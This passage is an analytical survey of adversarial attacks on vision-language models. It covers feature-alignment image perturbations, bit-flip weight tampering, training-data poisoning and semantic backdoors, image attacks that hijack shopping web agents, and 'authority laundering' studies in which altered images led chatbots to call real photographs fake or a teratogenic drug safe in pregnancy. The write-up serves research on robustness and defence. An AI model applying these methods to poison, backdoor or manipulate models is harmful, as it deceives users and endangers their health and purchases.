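The attack could also force the model to write lists of unrelated words, starting with "apple chair river happy walk". With the original question, it succeeded more than 90% of the time for lists of up to 60 words. Attacks on the captioners of the 2010s could not force even the phrase "a frisbee which is orange". VLMs can probably be pushed much further from a normal description because they learn to produce almost any text on request, while those captioners had learned only to write captions.

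The five targets in the main experiment were "None.", "Hello, Good morning.", two refusals and a request to repeat the question. A user who asks about the colour of a bus and receives a greeting will notice that something is wrong. The closest test to a false description used yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO photographs, with the target "No, there is nothing in the image". At a perturbation budget of 16/255, a language-model judge marked 95.6% of replies to new questions as wrong, compared with 39.6% for PGD and 22% for unaltered images. The false claim persists across questions, but it doesn't describe another scene, and a user would soon find the repetition odd. A consistent false account needs different answers that agree with one another, and a loss built around one fixed reply doesn't optimise for that.

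### Aligning every visual token

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's method, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), imitates the features of a target image, as the encoder-only attacks do, without specifying what the model should reply. It imitates these features across all the visual tokens that reach the language model.

TokRA first resizes the target image to the source's resolution, so that both produce the same number of tokens and the i-th token covers the same area in each. It then minimises

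loss = −(1/4) Σₛ (1/N) Σᵢ cos( fₛ,ᵢ(I′), fₛ,ᵢ(Iₜ) )

where fₛ,ᵢ is the i-th token in stream s, N is the number of tokens per stream, and the sum over s covers Qwen3-VL's four streams. The loss contains no question and no target text.

The attack by Jia and colleagues has to transfer to unknown models, so it pairs patches with similar content regardless of position. TokRA pairs patches by position, which suits it because the attacker knows the victim model's grid. A cat gives the language model the same input as the target image only when it is in the same place as the cat in the target.

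TokRA keeps each pixel change within the budget ε by setting δ = ε · tanh(δ_raw), so the optimiser can give δ_raw any value. With a budget of 4 levels and a δ_raw of 0.5, the pixel changes by 4 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.85 levels, which rounds to 2 when the image is saved. The attack runs for 500 steps and computes gradients through the model's image preprocessing, so it optimises the pixels of the file itself.

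The test used 469 pairs of COCO photographs from 102 categories, some closely related and some very different. For each altered image, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL to name the main object, describe the image in one sentence, say whether the target was present and say whether the source was present. They asked each of these four questions in a new conversation. The strict test requires the model to name the target, say that the target is present and the source is not, and give linguistically valid answers to all four questions.

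| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict test | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict test | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

The strict success rate on Qwen3-VL reached 72% at 16/255. The output-space attack used as a baseline stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255.

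This comparison understates how strong output-space attacks can be. The baseline's target was only a label, such as "cat", in reply to a question about the main object. Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as each token of the label was the model's most likely output, because further optimisation made the model's language worse. A larger budget cannot help much if the attack stops before using it, so this stopping rule probably accounts for part of the plateau. A stronger baseline would optimise several questions together, including "Is there a dog?" with the answer "No", and could add the attention loss from Attention Hijacking. Nobody has yet compared TokRA with such an attack.

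The strict test needs several questions because an attack can remove the source from a description without adding the target, or add the target without removing the source. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, an untargeted attack on the encoder, to aim at a target image. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images for which Qwen3-VL denied the source rose from 7.5% to 30.9%. Yet the model hardly ever named the target, and no image passed the strict test. The output-space baseline often inserted the target but left the source in place.

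### Which tokens matter

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack should align all four streams, but their own ablation at 4/255 supports this only in part.

| What the attack aligns | Strict test | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Main stream only | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| Three additional streams only | 50.1% | 89.8% |
| All four streams, before the merging step | 47.1% | 89.6% |
| All four streams, after merging (TokRA) | 38.2% | 80.6% |

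Aligning only the main stream isn't enough. Leaving it out worked better than including it, and so did aligning the features before the merging step. The main stream comes from the encoder's last layer, and the other three come from layers 8, 16 and 24 of 27. A change that makes layer 24 resemble the target probably makes the last layer resemble it somewhat too, so aligning the last layer as well may use up part of a small budget for little gain. Whatever the reason, an attacker can exceed 38.2% at 4/255.

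### The cat on the dog's steps

In the researchers' main example, the source shows a dog on sunlit stone steps and the target shows a tabby cat. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL names the cat, confirms that it is present and denies that there is a dog. Asked for a detailed description, it describes the tabby lying on the stone steps. This combination of the target's cat with the source's steps is semantic fusion. The image still passes the strict test because none of the strict questions is about the background.

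The strict rate therefore measures how often the main subject changed, not how often the whole scene did. The steps can reveal where a photograph was taken, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to hide the location. But they help an attacker deceive someone familiar with the place, because only the animal in the description is wrong. V-Attack is designed to change a single object, whereas TokRA produced this result even though it was designed to replace everything.

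Zhang and colleagues formally define an intermediate result called partial replacement, in which the answers are valid and the model confirms the target but fails to name the target or to deny the source. At a budget of 4/255, this happened for 42.4% of images with TokRA and 44.3% with the output-space baseline. As the budget grew, many of these cases became complete replacements with TokRA, but few did with the baseline.

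Partial replacement and fusion overlap but are not the same. A model that confirms both a cat and a dog may describe them together in one plausible scene, or it may contradict itself by calling the main object a dog in one conversation and denying any dog in another. The researchers counted partial replacements but only gave examples of fusion, so how often fusion occurs is unknown. They attribute fusion to the language model, which they say reconciles contradictory signals into one narrative. But the background tokens may have changed less than the animal tokens, in which case the language model described its input accurately. Checking whether the alignment of individual tokens matches the details in the description could distinguish the two explanations.

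Separate conversations also don't show what would happen in a real dialogue, where a model's statement that a cat is lying on the steps becomes part of its input for the next question. That might reinforce the false description, or a pointed question might lead the model to describe the dog instead.

### Video, and the limits of the test

TokRA needed even less noise on video. With a budget of 1/255, which produced almost no complete replacements in photographs, the strict success rate was 35.9%, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of the 128 video pairs. At 2/255, the strict rate was 63.3%.

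Zhang and colleagues mention that the videos came from a different dataset, which may have been easier. Qwen3-VL also combines two sampled frames into each set of visual tokens, which could contribute by letting the attack change twice as many pixel values per token. The number of sampled frames made little difference, with the strict rate at 2/255 staying between 55.5% and 63.3% for sampling rates from 0.5 to 4 frames per second.

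The researchers altered a film scene to resemble a video of someone peeling a potato. Qwen3-VL's description also fused the two videos. It described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but kept the film's woman, outdoor setting and "SHALIMAR" watermark. This long description was coherent, but when asked a short question about the main object, the model answered "banana", which appears in neither video.

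These rates show what is possible under favourable conditions. The attacker has the complete visual part of the model and feeds it the altered file directly. The researchers didn't test whether the effect survives compression or resizing, or whether it transfers to another model. For video, the victim must also sample the same frames that the attacker altered. The rates cover only two Qwen models, and on LLaVA-1.5 the optimisation did not converge within 500 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the answers, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. Wrong verdicts are less likely for "Yes" and "No" than for open descriptions, but the strict test also requires judging whether an object's name counts as correct.

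### Flipping bits in the weights

An attacker who can change the model doesn't have to alter the image at all. Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bit Becomes a Story*, changed individual bits in a captioner's weights. Faults of this kind can come from malicious circuits or from Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The researchers simulated the flips in software. Their method, BLADE, looks for flips that maximise

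J(c) = d(y, c) − λ · log PPL(c)

c is the new caption, y is a human reference caption, and d is the distance between their meanings, calculated from sentence embeddings. PPL is the perplexity that a small language model assigns to c, so clumsy text lowers J.

Testing every bit would take far too long, so BLADE ranks them first. The captioner stores each weight as an integer q from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale s. Suppose s is 0.002 and q is 5, or 00000101 in binary, so the weight is 0.010. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes q to 69 and the weight to 0.138. Flipping the lowest bit changes q to 4 and the weight to 0.008. BLADE multiplies the change in the weight by the gradient g of the current caption's loss:

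score = | g · Δw |

With a gradient of 0.5, the first flip scores 0.064 and the second 0.001. The score estimates how much a flip affects the current caption, but not whether the new caption will be false. BLADE therefore applies the highest-scoring flips, generates new captions and keeps the flips only if J rises.

The fluency term in J is very weak. With λ set to 0.005, a hundredfold rise in perplexity adds a penalty of only 0.023, which a slight increase in semantic distance can offset. A separate rule also favours readable text by applying a perplexity limit before the search can stop early. But even random flips produced well-formed captions, which suggests that much of the fluency comes from how little the flips disturb the model.

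Haider and colleagues compared BLADE with random flips and with two earlier methods, PBS and AttentionBreaker, which are designed to damage the model as much as possible. GPT-4o-mini scored 100 captions per test on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the ranges for BLIP-2 with 6.7 billion parameters on COCO, with 1 to 100 flipped bits.

| Method | Misdirection | Syntax | Similarity of form to the old caption | Combined score |
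|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 12–15 | 96–97 | 92–93 | 12–14 |
| PBS | 50–80 | 88–95 | 25–54 | 8–15 |
| AttentionBreaker | 4–8 | 98–99 | 97–99 | 4–6 |
| BLADE | 14–17 | 96–97 | 92–94 | 17–20 |

Misdirection measures how misleading the caption is about the image. BLADE scored 15.0 on average across all numbers of flips, and random flips scored 13.5. The gap was larger on a smaller BLIP-2 model with Flickr8k photographs, where BLADE scored 17.7 and random flips scored 13.0. These effects are modest for a search that takes more than five minutes per image.

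BLADE leads more clearly in the combined score, called the attack success rating. This score adds up lost faithfulness, misdirection and subtlety, so it is not the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The subtlety part also rewards edits that hardly matter. A harmless one-word change with no misdirection, no loss of faithfulness, a subtlety of 95 and a risk of 10 would earn 0.2 × 95 × 0.6 = 11.4 points.

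The score also drops to zero when a caption's form differs too much from the original's. This rule greatly lowers the score for PBS, whose captions had by far the most misdirection. It sensibly excludes long, noisy PBS captions like those Haider and colleagues show, which would fool nobody. But the average syntax scores of 88 or more suggest that other captions were readable. A person who reads a false caption never sees the correct one, so they cannot notice that its form has changed.

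The errors in BLADE's examples are small. "Two people sitting on a bench" became "a man sitting on a bench", and a wall became a ledge. The caption didn't change in 18% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers restored the original weights before each photograph and searched for new flips, so their results don't show that one set of flips would falsify the captions of other pictures, which is what an attacker who tampers with a deployed model would need.

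### Poisoned training data

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) attacks a model through its training data. The attacker adds ordinary-looking pictures with matching texts, and the trained model then writes false descriptions of a whole class of unaltered photographs.

Suppose the attacker wants a VLM to praise junk food. The attacker starts with pictures of nutritious meals, has one model caption them and has another rewrite the captions to stress how healthy the food is. The attacker then alters each picture so that its encoder features resemble those of a junk food picture:

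minimise ‖f(x_poison) − f(x_junk)‖₂, with ‖x_poison − x_healthy‖∞ ≤ 8/255

A person inspecting the result sees a healthy meal with suitable text. But the visual encoder produces features close to those of a burger, so the language part learns to connect burger features with praise for vitamins and protein. This attack also uses feature alignment, but it perturbs the training data and leaves the user's photograph clean. The attacker needs only the victim's visual encoder. One poisoned image took 86 seconds to make.

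Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 image descriptions and added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. In two tasks, the poisoning was meant to make the model confuse one label with another. An attack succeeded only if the reply named the false label and didn't mention the true one. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the success rate exceeded 60%. With more than 50, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden over 95% of the time and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard question-answering tests hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would not reveal the poisoning.

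The other two tasks were to produce persuasive text, one presenting junk food as healthy and the other video games as good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each reply supported the false claim, and human evaluators agreed with it on 99% of 270 replies per task. The evaluators also rated the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance to the image. The poisoned models' replies remained coherent and mostly relevant, though relevance dropped slightly in the junk food task.

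Even without poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 described playing video games as good for physical health in about half of the test images, so any success rate for this task should be compared with a baseline of about 50%. The evaluators rated the quality of the text, not whether they believed it, so the ratings don't show that it persuaded anyone.

The effect persisted when Xu and colleagues asked the question for each task in three new ways that had not appeared in training, so the poison isn't tied to the wording of one prompt as an output-space attack is. It also survived JPEG compression of the training images in three of the four tasks. Poison made with a different VLM was weaker but generally still worked. One exception was the junk food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2, where adding more poison did not reliably strengthen the attack.

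It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models. Fifty samples make up 1.4% of a very small dataset. If the share matters more than the number, an attacker would need about 14,000 samples in a dataset of a million. LLaVA's visual encoder also stayed frozen during fine-tuning. If a developer trained the encoder too, the matched features might no longer match.

Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, present BadSem, an attack that poisons training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger is a mismatch between the question and the picture. For example, the question may describe a white curtain in the picture as red. A question about a red bus gets a normal answer if the bus is red. A user can therefore set off the backdoor by accidentally misdescribing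 the picture, without seeing or adding any special pattern.

BadSem had an average success rate above 98% across four VLMs, and it remained highly effective when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Unlike Shadowcast, it needs no access to a visual encoder. But the triggered model produces an output the attacker fixed in advance, so BadSem is less useful than Shadowcast for generating a believable description of the picture. Neither system prompt instructions nor further fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

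## Misleading people through deployed assistants, from 2024

A false description causes harm when a person or program relies on it. A shopping agent may buy the wrong product, or a person may take a medicine that an assistant has wrongly called safe. Researchers have tested the first kind of case with programs that act on captions, and the second with chatbots that answer questions about pictures.

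### A false caption inside a web agent

A web agent uses a language model to operate a browser for a user. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 attack tasks for such agents on test versions of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change only their own content. In the image attacks, the attacker changes each pixel value in one picture by at most 16 of 256 levels, and the picture fills less than 5% of the page. The attacker's goal might be to make the agent report a wrong price or put the attacker's item in the cart.

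Some agents pass each picture through a small open captioner and give the caption to the main model along with a screenshot. An attacker can download the captioner and, as Show-and-Fool did, use PGD to find noise that makes it write a chosen text. This requires no access to the main model. The attack put the chosen text into 92% of captions. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o as the main model, and in up to 67% with the older GPT-4V. GPT-4o also had the screenshot, where the picture probably still looked normal to it because the noise was optimised for the captioner.

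When they had no open captioner to attack, Wu and colleagues used four CLIP encoders to make the adversarial image. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them served the attacker's goal and 19% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10% without captions. GPT-4o thus acted on half of its own false captions, perhaps because noise that misleads it about a single picture also misleads it about the screenshot. Success also depended on the rest of the page, ranging in a simplified test from 13% for a small picture with a written description beside it to 55% for a large picture without one.

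Some agents have a second model that judges whether the task is complete and can trigger another attempt. When this evaluator received a clean caption, the captioner attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When it received the false caption as well, the rate rose from 31% to 36%, because the evaluator sometimes rejected correct work and gave instructions that served the attacker's goal. These changes represent 10 or 12 tasks out of 200, so their exact size is uncertain.

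All these rates apply to agents that have already reached the altered picture, on tasks that an agent had completed without an attack. They don't measure how often an agent would come across such a picture while browsing.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on other agents and counted only clicks that the browser executed. The attack succeeded in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases, but in only 0% to 5.5% when the page layout or neighbouring products differed from those used to build the image. The lower rates don't show that agents have become safer, because Han and colleagues used different main models and had to adapt the attack to agents without a captioner.

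Han and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded in an average of 91.9% of cases on open-weight models. After the wrong choice, the agent usually finished the purchase or booking. The same images worked in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on models from other families, and they did not attack any commercial models. According to *AgentHijack* (2026), robustness studies of such agents usually do not separate what the model writes, what the agent does and what changes on the site. These results can differ widely, as in the 2024 tests, where the rates were 92% for false captions and 31% for completed goals.

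### The adversary, the model and the observer

A chatbot's false description can do harm only if a person believes it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation with three parties. The model is a deployed VLM that receives an image and a question. The adversary controls the image and sometimes the question. The observer is usually a person who sees the image, the question and the reply.

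An attack succeeds only if the reply serves the adversary's purpose and the exchange looks ordinary to the observer. If the noise makes the observer suspicious, the attack has failed, even if the model gives the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues call the result AI authority laundering. Readers might dismiss a claim from an anonymous account but accept it from an assistant they trust. The model breaks no rule, since it honestly reports what it perceives in the image. Training a model to be honest therefore doesn't prevent the attack, and a reputation for honesty makes the false answer more convincing.

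Zhang and colleagues work out the most such attacks could achieve by imagining an attacker, called the perception oracle, who fully controls what the model perceives. This attacker shows the observer one image (the source), gives the model another (the target) and in some settings also writes the question. The model then answers honestly about the target. If no target would lead an honest model to the reply the attacker wants, no real attack of this kind can produce that reply either.

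In their example, the adversary wants people to believe that Elon Musk has died. The source is a headline saying that a famous billionaire has passed away, and the target is a photograph of Musk. If the model is asked who died today, the attack fails because the model can look up the news, find no such report and reject the story. A photograph of Musk is not evidence of his death, and the model could not honestly give the false answer from any other picture either.

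The adversary therefore changes the question to "who is it?" The model receives a photograph of Musk and correctly replies "Elon Musk". The observer, however, sees a headline about a dead billionaire, combines it with the trusted assistant's reply, and wrongly concludes that Musk has died. A fact-check of the reply alone would find no error, because the reply doesn't mention a death.

This trick depends on the adversary choosing the question. A reader who asks directly whether Musk has died should still get the right answer. But on the social network X, users can question the chatbot Grok in public, so an adversary can ask the question and let others read the exchange.

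The oracle sets a limit only for attacks that make the model perceive a different image. An output-space attack, such as Attention Hijacking, can force a reply that would not be an honest answer about any image, though it needs white-box access.

### False news

Zhang and colleagues tested six production models in seven case studies, ranging from conspiracy theories to shopping advice. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 15,000 steps on several public CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to bring an image's features close to those of a target image or text. They deliberately used an old method, reasoning that a more capable attacker could only do better. They chose suitable sources and targets by hand, so their success rates do not apply to arbitrary pairs of images.

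The paper's abstract reports success rates of 22% to 100% for identity manipulation and for evading explicit-content filters, which often passed altered versions of images they had blocked. These rates don't include the results for news and medicine.

For the news test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, using the text "fake news" as the target. They asked each model five times per photograph whether it was authentic, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies.

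| Model | Replies calling the altered photograph fake | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | 40 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 39 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 27 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 15 |

According to the paper's text, all models except Claude were fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen was also fooled less than half the time. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once in five attempts. This would help an adversary who can repeat the question and share only the best reply. With only eight photographs, a different selection could change the averages considerably.

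It is also unclear whether the models called the photographs fake because the noise conveyed the idea of fake news, as intended, or because they detected the noise itself. In another test, models shown an original and its altered copy could identify the altered one, and they pointed to visible noise. ChatGPT replied that the moon landing image appeared "altered / synthetic", which is true of the file, but a reader would take it as a statement about the landing.

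Separating the two explanations would require adding equally strong noise aimed at a neutral target, such as "a photograph", and asking the same question. The main results include neither this comparison nor a rate for the unaltered photographs. An attacker may not care which explanation is right, but if the noise alone is enough, the attacker isn't controlling what the model perceives, and the result is little evidence of how well the perception oracle works in practice.

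### Medical and food advice

This doubt doesn't apply to the medical case, because noise alone would be unlikely to make a drug look safe. The attack altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would identify it as Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. When asked whether the pictured product was safe to take during pregnancy, ChatGPT said it generally was. Five other models, including Grok 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also called it safe in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning.

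The replies were very consistent, but all 25 from those five models concern the same picture, so they don't show how often the attack would work on other medicines. The attack also needed a budget of 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, because with a smaller one the models could read the name on the package. At that strength, people may well notice the noise.

In the opposite direction, the researchers altered a picture of the painkiller Tylenol to resemble Roaccutane, and Grok warned that it could severely harm the baby. When the question allowed a long answer, Grok also named Roaccutane, which would alert an attentive reader. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the false warning without naming the drug. The question to ChatGPT had likewise asked for "the bottom line" without explanations.

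Grok also endorsed eating a death cap that the attack had made resemble an oyster mushroom. In another example, it recommended cooking a poisonous pufferfish altered to resemble a rockfish, and gave a recipe. These single examples show that such advice is possible, but not how often it occurs.

### People and products

In a larger test, on identity, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to make each resemble each of the other nine, producing 90 images. Grok 4.2 named the chosen person for 54.4% of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus for 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick for 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 22.2%. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, so the attack hid the real identity far more reliably than it produced the chosen one. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, almost no image produced the chosen name.

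Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 took no part in this test because they refuse to identify people in photographs. They also refused when the researchers showed them a news report about a drug arrest, altered to resemble a picture of Musk. Grok and Qwen named Musk as its subject every time. But when the article reported the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him, Claude and GPT identified the subject as Musk in every attempt. Their refusals evidently depend on context and do not reliably prevent false identification.

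These attacks worked only when the noise covered the whole screenshot, including the text. When the researchers altered only the photograph, every model answered correctly or at least did not name Musk. The attack also failed when they asked what the article said about the person, as the model read the headline and used a web search to find the right name.

In the shopping cases, the models first recommended a Casio watch worth $440 over one worth $50. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to resemble a Rolex to the encoders, all the models recommended it instead. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended a candy watch among Amazon search results after the researchers altered its picture to resemble an Apple Watch. The researchers used a screenshot and asked for a recommendation, so this test doesn't show that the agent would have bought the candy.

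### Are these attacks practical?

In 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* described adversarial examples as a concrete AI safety problem. Four years later, many researchers still doubted that they mattered in practice. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and checked whether well-known work had new ideas, a real system and a threat model. Florian Tramèr, who later co-wrote the paper on authority laundering, gave a talk that year asking whether research on adversarial machine learning matters.

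The sceptics argue that attackers rarely need invisible noise, because they can confuse a car's camera by putting a sticker on a sign and can often mislead a chatbot by publishing a lie. Chatbots have given false answers without any such noise. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist whose article SoylentNews reposted, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated this to users. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reports that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it asked them about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images.

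Tests on web agents partly support the sceptics. Wu and colleagues found that instructions written into a product's text achieved the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks, more than any image attack on GPT-4o. Han and colleagues found no such advantage, since their text attack succeeded in only 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues add that a seller can more plausibly deny having altered a picture than having written instructions to an agent.

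Zhang and colleagues reply that adversarial noise becomes useful when people trust the assistant. A visibly doctored photograph of the moon landing would convince few people that the original is fake. With an adversarial image, readers see the familiar photograph while the assistant casts doubt on its authenticity.

The attack can also be harder to expose than a forged screenshot of a chatbot reply. A sceptical reader can expose the forgery by giving the chatbot the same image and question, but if the image is adversarial, the chatbot may return the same false answer. A reverse image search may not help either, since Google returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. But a reader may discover the deception by finding another copy of the photograph or asking for more detail.

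Carlini took a different view by 2024. He wrote that adversarial examples used to be an academic concern because few people used the models in practice, but that wide deployment now gives attackers a motive. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the attacks have become practical, meaning that an outsider can carry them out on commercial models with public tools. The claim that attackers will prefer them is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues discuss what platforms should do if such attacks start to appear outside research, and they report no case of anyone using one to deceive the public. Attackers have the strongest reason to use this method when the picture must look authentic and readers are likely to check it with an assistant. For an invented product review or a rumour without a picture, a false web page is easier.

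### From false replies to false beliefs

Zhang and colleagues ask "what can an attacker cause a human user to believe as a result?" They measured the models' replies but did not show the exchanges to readers to find out whether anyone believed them. They also did not test the second condition for success, that the exchange looks ordinary, although they acknowledge that some of the noise is visible.

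The evidence that people rely on deployed assistants comes from ordinary use. *Asking Grok* (2026) is a large multilingual study of how people use Grok in social media conversations. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined Grok's verdicts on 24,439 posts that users had asked it to check. Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Survey respondents' median estimate of this share was between 45% and 54%, close to the actual figure.

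So people ask Grok to check claims and do not expect it to confirm all of them. Because so many of its verdicts are negative, a false verdict that a genuine photograph is fake would not stand out. The verdicts and survey estimates do not show whether people change their minds after reading a reply, and the studies by Wu, Han and Zhang and their colleagues do not measure this either.

An experiment could show people the same altered photograph with a false reply, a correct reply or no reply, and then ask whether the event took place. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of the reply. Asking afterwards whether anything looked wrong with the picture would show how often the noise gave the attack away. The success rates for models cannot replace such a test. If a model gave the false answer in 67.5% of cases and one reader in ten believed it, about 7% of the exchanges would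 mislead their reader; if half believed it, about 34% would. (Both shares of believing readers are invented.)

### What the companies have said

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response. They describe no contact with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the other developers whose models they tested.

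Companies have responded to simpler forms of manipulation. Google told the BBC that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free" and that it was working against attempts to game its AI tools. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert efforts to influence its tools. Both companies pointed out that they warn users about mistakes. Paz reported in *Poisoned Typeface* that a custom font could make assistants read harmless text where users saw dangerous instructions. Every vendor except Microsoft replied that the problem was out of scope.

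## Defences and how far they hold, from 2023

A defender can change the visual encoder, clean the image before it reaches the encoder, or check the text that comes out. How well each defence appears to work depends on what the attacker in the test knew. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan fitted LLaVA with FARE, a version of CLIP's encoder retrained to resist perturbations. Images built to attack ordinary CLIP with a perturbation budget of 8/255 hardly harmed this model, whose captions still had a CIDEr score of 114.1. When the images were built to attack FARE itself with the same budget, the score fell to 19.1.

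### Retraining the encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced FARE in *Robust CLIP*. They start from CLIP's encoder f₀ and train a copy f to minimise, on average over the training images x,

max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²

For each image, PGD searches for the noise δ that moves the features from f, the encoder being trained, furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image. A training step then adjusts f to bring the two sets of features closer together. Because δ can be zero, this also keeps the features of clean images close to CLIP's. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language part.

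Such training counters feature alignment by limiting how far noise can move an image's embedding. Suppose, for illustration, that an encoder places a photograph of a dog and one of a cat 10 units apart, and no noise within the budget can move the dog photograph's embedding by more than 3 units. It then stays at least 7 units away from the cat's. But FARE guarantees no such limit, because it only reduces the largest shift that PGD found on the training images.

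Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's features also limits how robust FARE can become. They instead used encoders pretrained on adversarial images. One of them, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder and learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did, but with adversarial noise added to the images. Its features differ from CLIP's, so the team had to retrain LLaVA's projector and language model to use them.

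This is expensive, so they first tested which encoders were suitable. They fitted a linear map W from each encoder's features to CLIP's by minimising

1 − cos( f₀(x), W · f(x) )

and then attacked the mapped features in ordinary classification tests. Encoders pretrained on images and captions did well. Those trained adversarially only on ImageNet did worse, and one of these also performed poorly once it was part of LLaVA.

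Malik and colleagues also trained the whole model on adversarial images:

min over θ: average over (x, p, y) of max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, p, y)

Here θ is the weights being trained, p is the prompt, y is the correct text, and L is the negative log probability of y. Three PGD steps at 4/255 produce the noise, and the projector and language model then learn to write the correct text despite it. The encoder stays fixed because updating it made the model less robust. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO.

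| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| CLIP, with adversarial training of the model | 77.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the model | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

The attacker in these tests knew the defence and computed gradients through the defended model. The stronger attack tries several human captions as the text to suppress, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images that withstood it. It cut FARE's score at 8/255 from 48.6 to 17.9, so testing with only the weaker attack would have greatly overstated FARE's robustness. The best model in the table still lost half of its clean score.

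Adversarial training of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it made captions of clean images worse and gave no protection. The language model apparently cannot learn to write the correct text from features that noise can change almost arbitrarily.

### Forcing a text on a robust model

Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 25 COCO photographs, using 10,000 steps of APGD to try to elicit one of three texts: an invitation to visit a website, "Please Reset Your Password" or an insult. Unlike ordinary CLIP, FARE partly resisted the attacks at lower perturbation budgets, but at 8/255 they "again become largely successful". Both versions with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks and still produced good captions.

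*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) gives exact rates for a test with the same three texts and the same number of photographs. Sim-CLIP is another retrained version of CLIP. Robust-LLaVA-G uses a large encoder that was adversarially pretrained on images and captions, then adversarially trained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Success, 2/255 | Success, 4/255 | Success, 8/255 | CIDEr of the captions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
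| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| FARE | 0% | 0% | 12% | 53.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 71.7 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 109.6 |

Attacks on FARE succeeded in 9 of 75 attempts (12%), which hardly fits the description "largely successful". The difference may come partly from the image size. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of the original 224 × 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change. But *Robust-LLaVA* also describes FARE as breaking at 8/255 based on those nine cases, so the wording in both studies may overstate the results. At 8/255, FARE blocked most of the forced texts, but its captions became much less accurate, as the last column of the table shows.

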